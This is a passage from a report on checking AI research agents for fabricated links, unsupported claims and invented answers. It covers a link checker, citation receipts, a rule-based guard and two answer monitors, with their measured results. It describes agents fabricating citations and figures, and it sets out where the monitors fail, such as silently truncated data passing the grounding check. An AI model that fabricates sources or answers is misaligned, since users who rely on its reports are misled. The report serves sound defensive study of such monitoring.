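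Rao and colleagues gave the agent a link checker, urlhealth, so that it could correct its citations before answering. The tool is 83 lines of code and uses the archive method described earlier to label each address as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. The model can then replace a bad link and check the new one.

On 435 expert questions, this removed nearly all of the links that the tool could identify as dead or invented:

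| Model | Dead or invented links, without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because between 10 and 20% of the models' proposed links were classed as "unknown". When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from another run in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, the unknown links for GPT-5.1, about 20% of its total, could add roughly two percentage points of dead links, several times the 0.6% in the table.

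The model also has to act on the labels. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad, and 48 invented links remained.

Rao and colleagues did not check whether the new links supported the statements. The correction loop could even make unsupported statements harder to spot, because an agent told that its link is dead may replace it with a link to any live page on the same subject, even if the statement never had a source.

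As a stricter alternative, Rao and colleagues suggest letting an agent cite only pages it has visited. A harness can enforce this by checking each link against its log and removing any the agent never fetched. That would stop invented addresses from reaching the user, without needing a web archive or having to guess what a 403 error means.

### Tying a claim to a passage

Even when the agent did fetch the cited page, someone who wants to check a statement may have to search through thousands of words. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) criticises current research agents for keeping no record that links each claim to its evidence. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, designed a receipt that does this. It records:

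- the claim's exact position in the answer
- the start and end of the supporting passage, with its wording and hash
- the version of the page that the agent read
- a hash of everything the agent did, in order, up to its answer

Another hash links all of these, so the hashes no longer match if someone attaches a genuine receipt to a different claim. Ordinary citations and logs lack this protection, since a genuine one can be attached to the wrong statement.

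Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions, such as swapping the claim, the passage, the page version or the run, and their checker caught 1,275 of them. It caught 99.2% of the swapped claims. Matching a citation to a log by run number alone caught 22.7%. The checker also rejected outdated page versions in 189 of 190 cases.

If the harness saves each page as the agent read it, anyone can later check the report against that copy, even if the page has since changed.

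These results are about tampering, however, and an agent that misreads a page hasn't tampered with anything. To find out whether the passages supported the claims, Hu and colleagues had people label 384 pairs of claim and passage, half of which turned out to be unsupported. They then compared several rules for accepting a claim:

| Rule | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
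| The receipt is valid | 93.8% | 1.0% |
| At least half of the claim's words are in the passage | 32.3% | 11.5% |
| An LLM judge finds support | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| A rule-based "guard" finds no conflict | 7.3% | 14.6% |

A valid receipt is therefore almost no evidence that the passage supports the claim. In a working agent, adding receipts did not change the share of unsupported claims that it accepted, which stayed at 28.8%. Adding the guard without receipts lowered that share to 9.1%.

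The guard starts with the word-overlap rule and then requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage. It also rejects the claim if the claim contains one term from a listed pair of opposites and the passage contains the other. It did slightly better than the LLM judge, accepting 14 of the 192 unsupported claims where the judge accepted 23. On kinds of wording that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its development, it still accepted only 9.4% of unsupported claims.

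Even so, the guard would probably accept the false sentence about 19 March if the cited passage contained both dates, because all of the words, names and dates would match. Its list of opposites has only 23 pairs, 15 of which are colours. The list includes "opened" and "closed", but extending that pair to "reopen" and "close" would make the guard reject the true sentence along with the false one, because the passage that gives the closing date also contains "reopen".

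In everyday use, most of the guard's warnings could be false alarms. Half of the claims in the test were unsupported, but a good summariser might get only 5% of its statements wrong. Out of 1,000 statements, 50 would then be unsupported and 950 supported, and at the rates in the table the guard would flag

50 × 0.927 ≈ 46 unsupported statements

950 × 0.146 ≈ 139 supported statements

Three out of four warnings would be wrong, compared with about 71% of the LLM judge's. A harness that deleted every flagged statement would therefore remove far more good content than bad. Showing the reader the passage next to the flagged statement would be safer, and the receipt makes this easy.

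Hu and colleagues used a fixed collection of documents and saved copies of pages, not the live web. The design also depends on the harness recording each page accurately, because the receipt will preserve any mistake in that record.

### A monitor that asks for a correction

A program can also check an answer while the agent still has time to fix it. Kaynar and colleagues first tried this by asking a language model whether each final answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and almost as many, 39, were of correct ones. The model had no way to verify which answers were right.

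They replaced it with a series of four checks, only one of which uses a language model:

| Stage | What it does | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | Looks for the answer's main values in the tool results, and vetoes the answer if none of them is there | Code |
| Surface | Asks the agent to restate its result if the answer contains no value to check | Code |
| Recompute | Recalculates totals, averages and counts from the data, and vetoes the answer if they differ | Code |
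| Drift | Vetoes an answer to a materially different question | Language model |

A correct total might not appear in any tool result, so the monitor recalculates totals before the grounding check can veto them. A vetoed answer goes back to the agent with advice, and the agent may revise it once. A supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the run after an error appears and can step in up to five times.

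| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without the drift check | Full monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The full monitor reduced fabrication by more than a third and increased correct answers, so it wasn't just making agents give up. Its effect varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The recompute stage may have caused some of that loss, because it misread certain tasks and vetoed correct results.

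Kaynar and colleagues did not test the supervisor separately from the final checks. The supervisor is a stronger model than any of the agents, and its advice includes retrying a timeout and looking for another source, so it may account for many of the extra correct answers. A second attempt alone could also help, and the experiment did not compare against agents asked to revise at random. On fabrication alone, the monitor without the drift check did about as well as the one-line honesty instruction described earlier, which reached 13.7%.

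The monitor did worst on partial data, the fault most like a web page that has been cut short. It took no action in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The supervisor responds to errors, and a truncated result doesn't produce one. The grounding check doesn't help because the agent's figures do come from the rows it received. An accurate summary of a silently truncated web page would pass for the same reason.

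The grounding rule is also lenient because it requires only one matching value. A summary with the right dates and an invented cost would pass. The rule makes sense for questions with one main answer, which Kaynar and colleagues mostly asked, but a page summary contains several claims, and each needs to be checked.

### A monitor that withholds answers

Gurram tested a stricter rule. His monitor uses no language model and takes only about seven millionths of a second per run. It withholds the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains any number that is missing from the tool results. (It also records words that express uncertainty, but does nothing about them.)

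At first the monitor appeared to work well. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. But it did so by withholding a third of all answers, and a monitor that withholds answers always reduces the number of wrong ones. If it had picked the same number at random, the share would have fallen to

55.8% × (1 − 0.335) ≈ 37.1%

So only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

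Even that small advantage disappeared when Gurram replaced the unreliable word matching with his check of the actual calls and values. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of the tasks this check could score. In a separate run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those tasks wrong, whereas it would have got about 130 wrong in a random selection of 186. Differences between runs may explain part of the shortfall, but there is no sign that the monitor was better than chance. Gurram has withdrawn his earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools.

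The number check was the weakest part. It withheld 62 answers, and by the original scoring only 24% of them were wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall, so it was more likely to block a good answer than random selection would have been. One reason is that it treated any digits as a factual claim, including list numbering and the separate parts of a date such as 2026-03-08. If an agent presented the four facts in the Eastmere notice as a numbered list, the check could withhold the summary because "4" doesn't appear in the notice. It would also reject the correct statement that the bridge will be shut for 11 days, because the agent worked that number out from the dates.

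Better code could fix the list numbers and the dates. Calculated values are harder, because checking them would require knowing which calculation the agent had made. Kaynar and colleagues' recompute stage handles only totals, averages and counts.

The two monitors also handle false alarms differently. Gurram's withholds the answer from the user, while Kaynar's lets the agent defend or correct it. A reasonable design for page summaries would combine Gurram's strict rule with Kaynar's response by checking every figure and, when one is missing from the page, sending the sentence back to the agent with the relevant passage. Neither study tested this combination, and it would still miss the wrong closing date, because 19 March is on the page.
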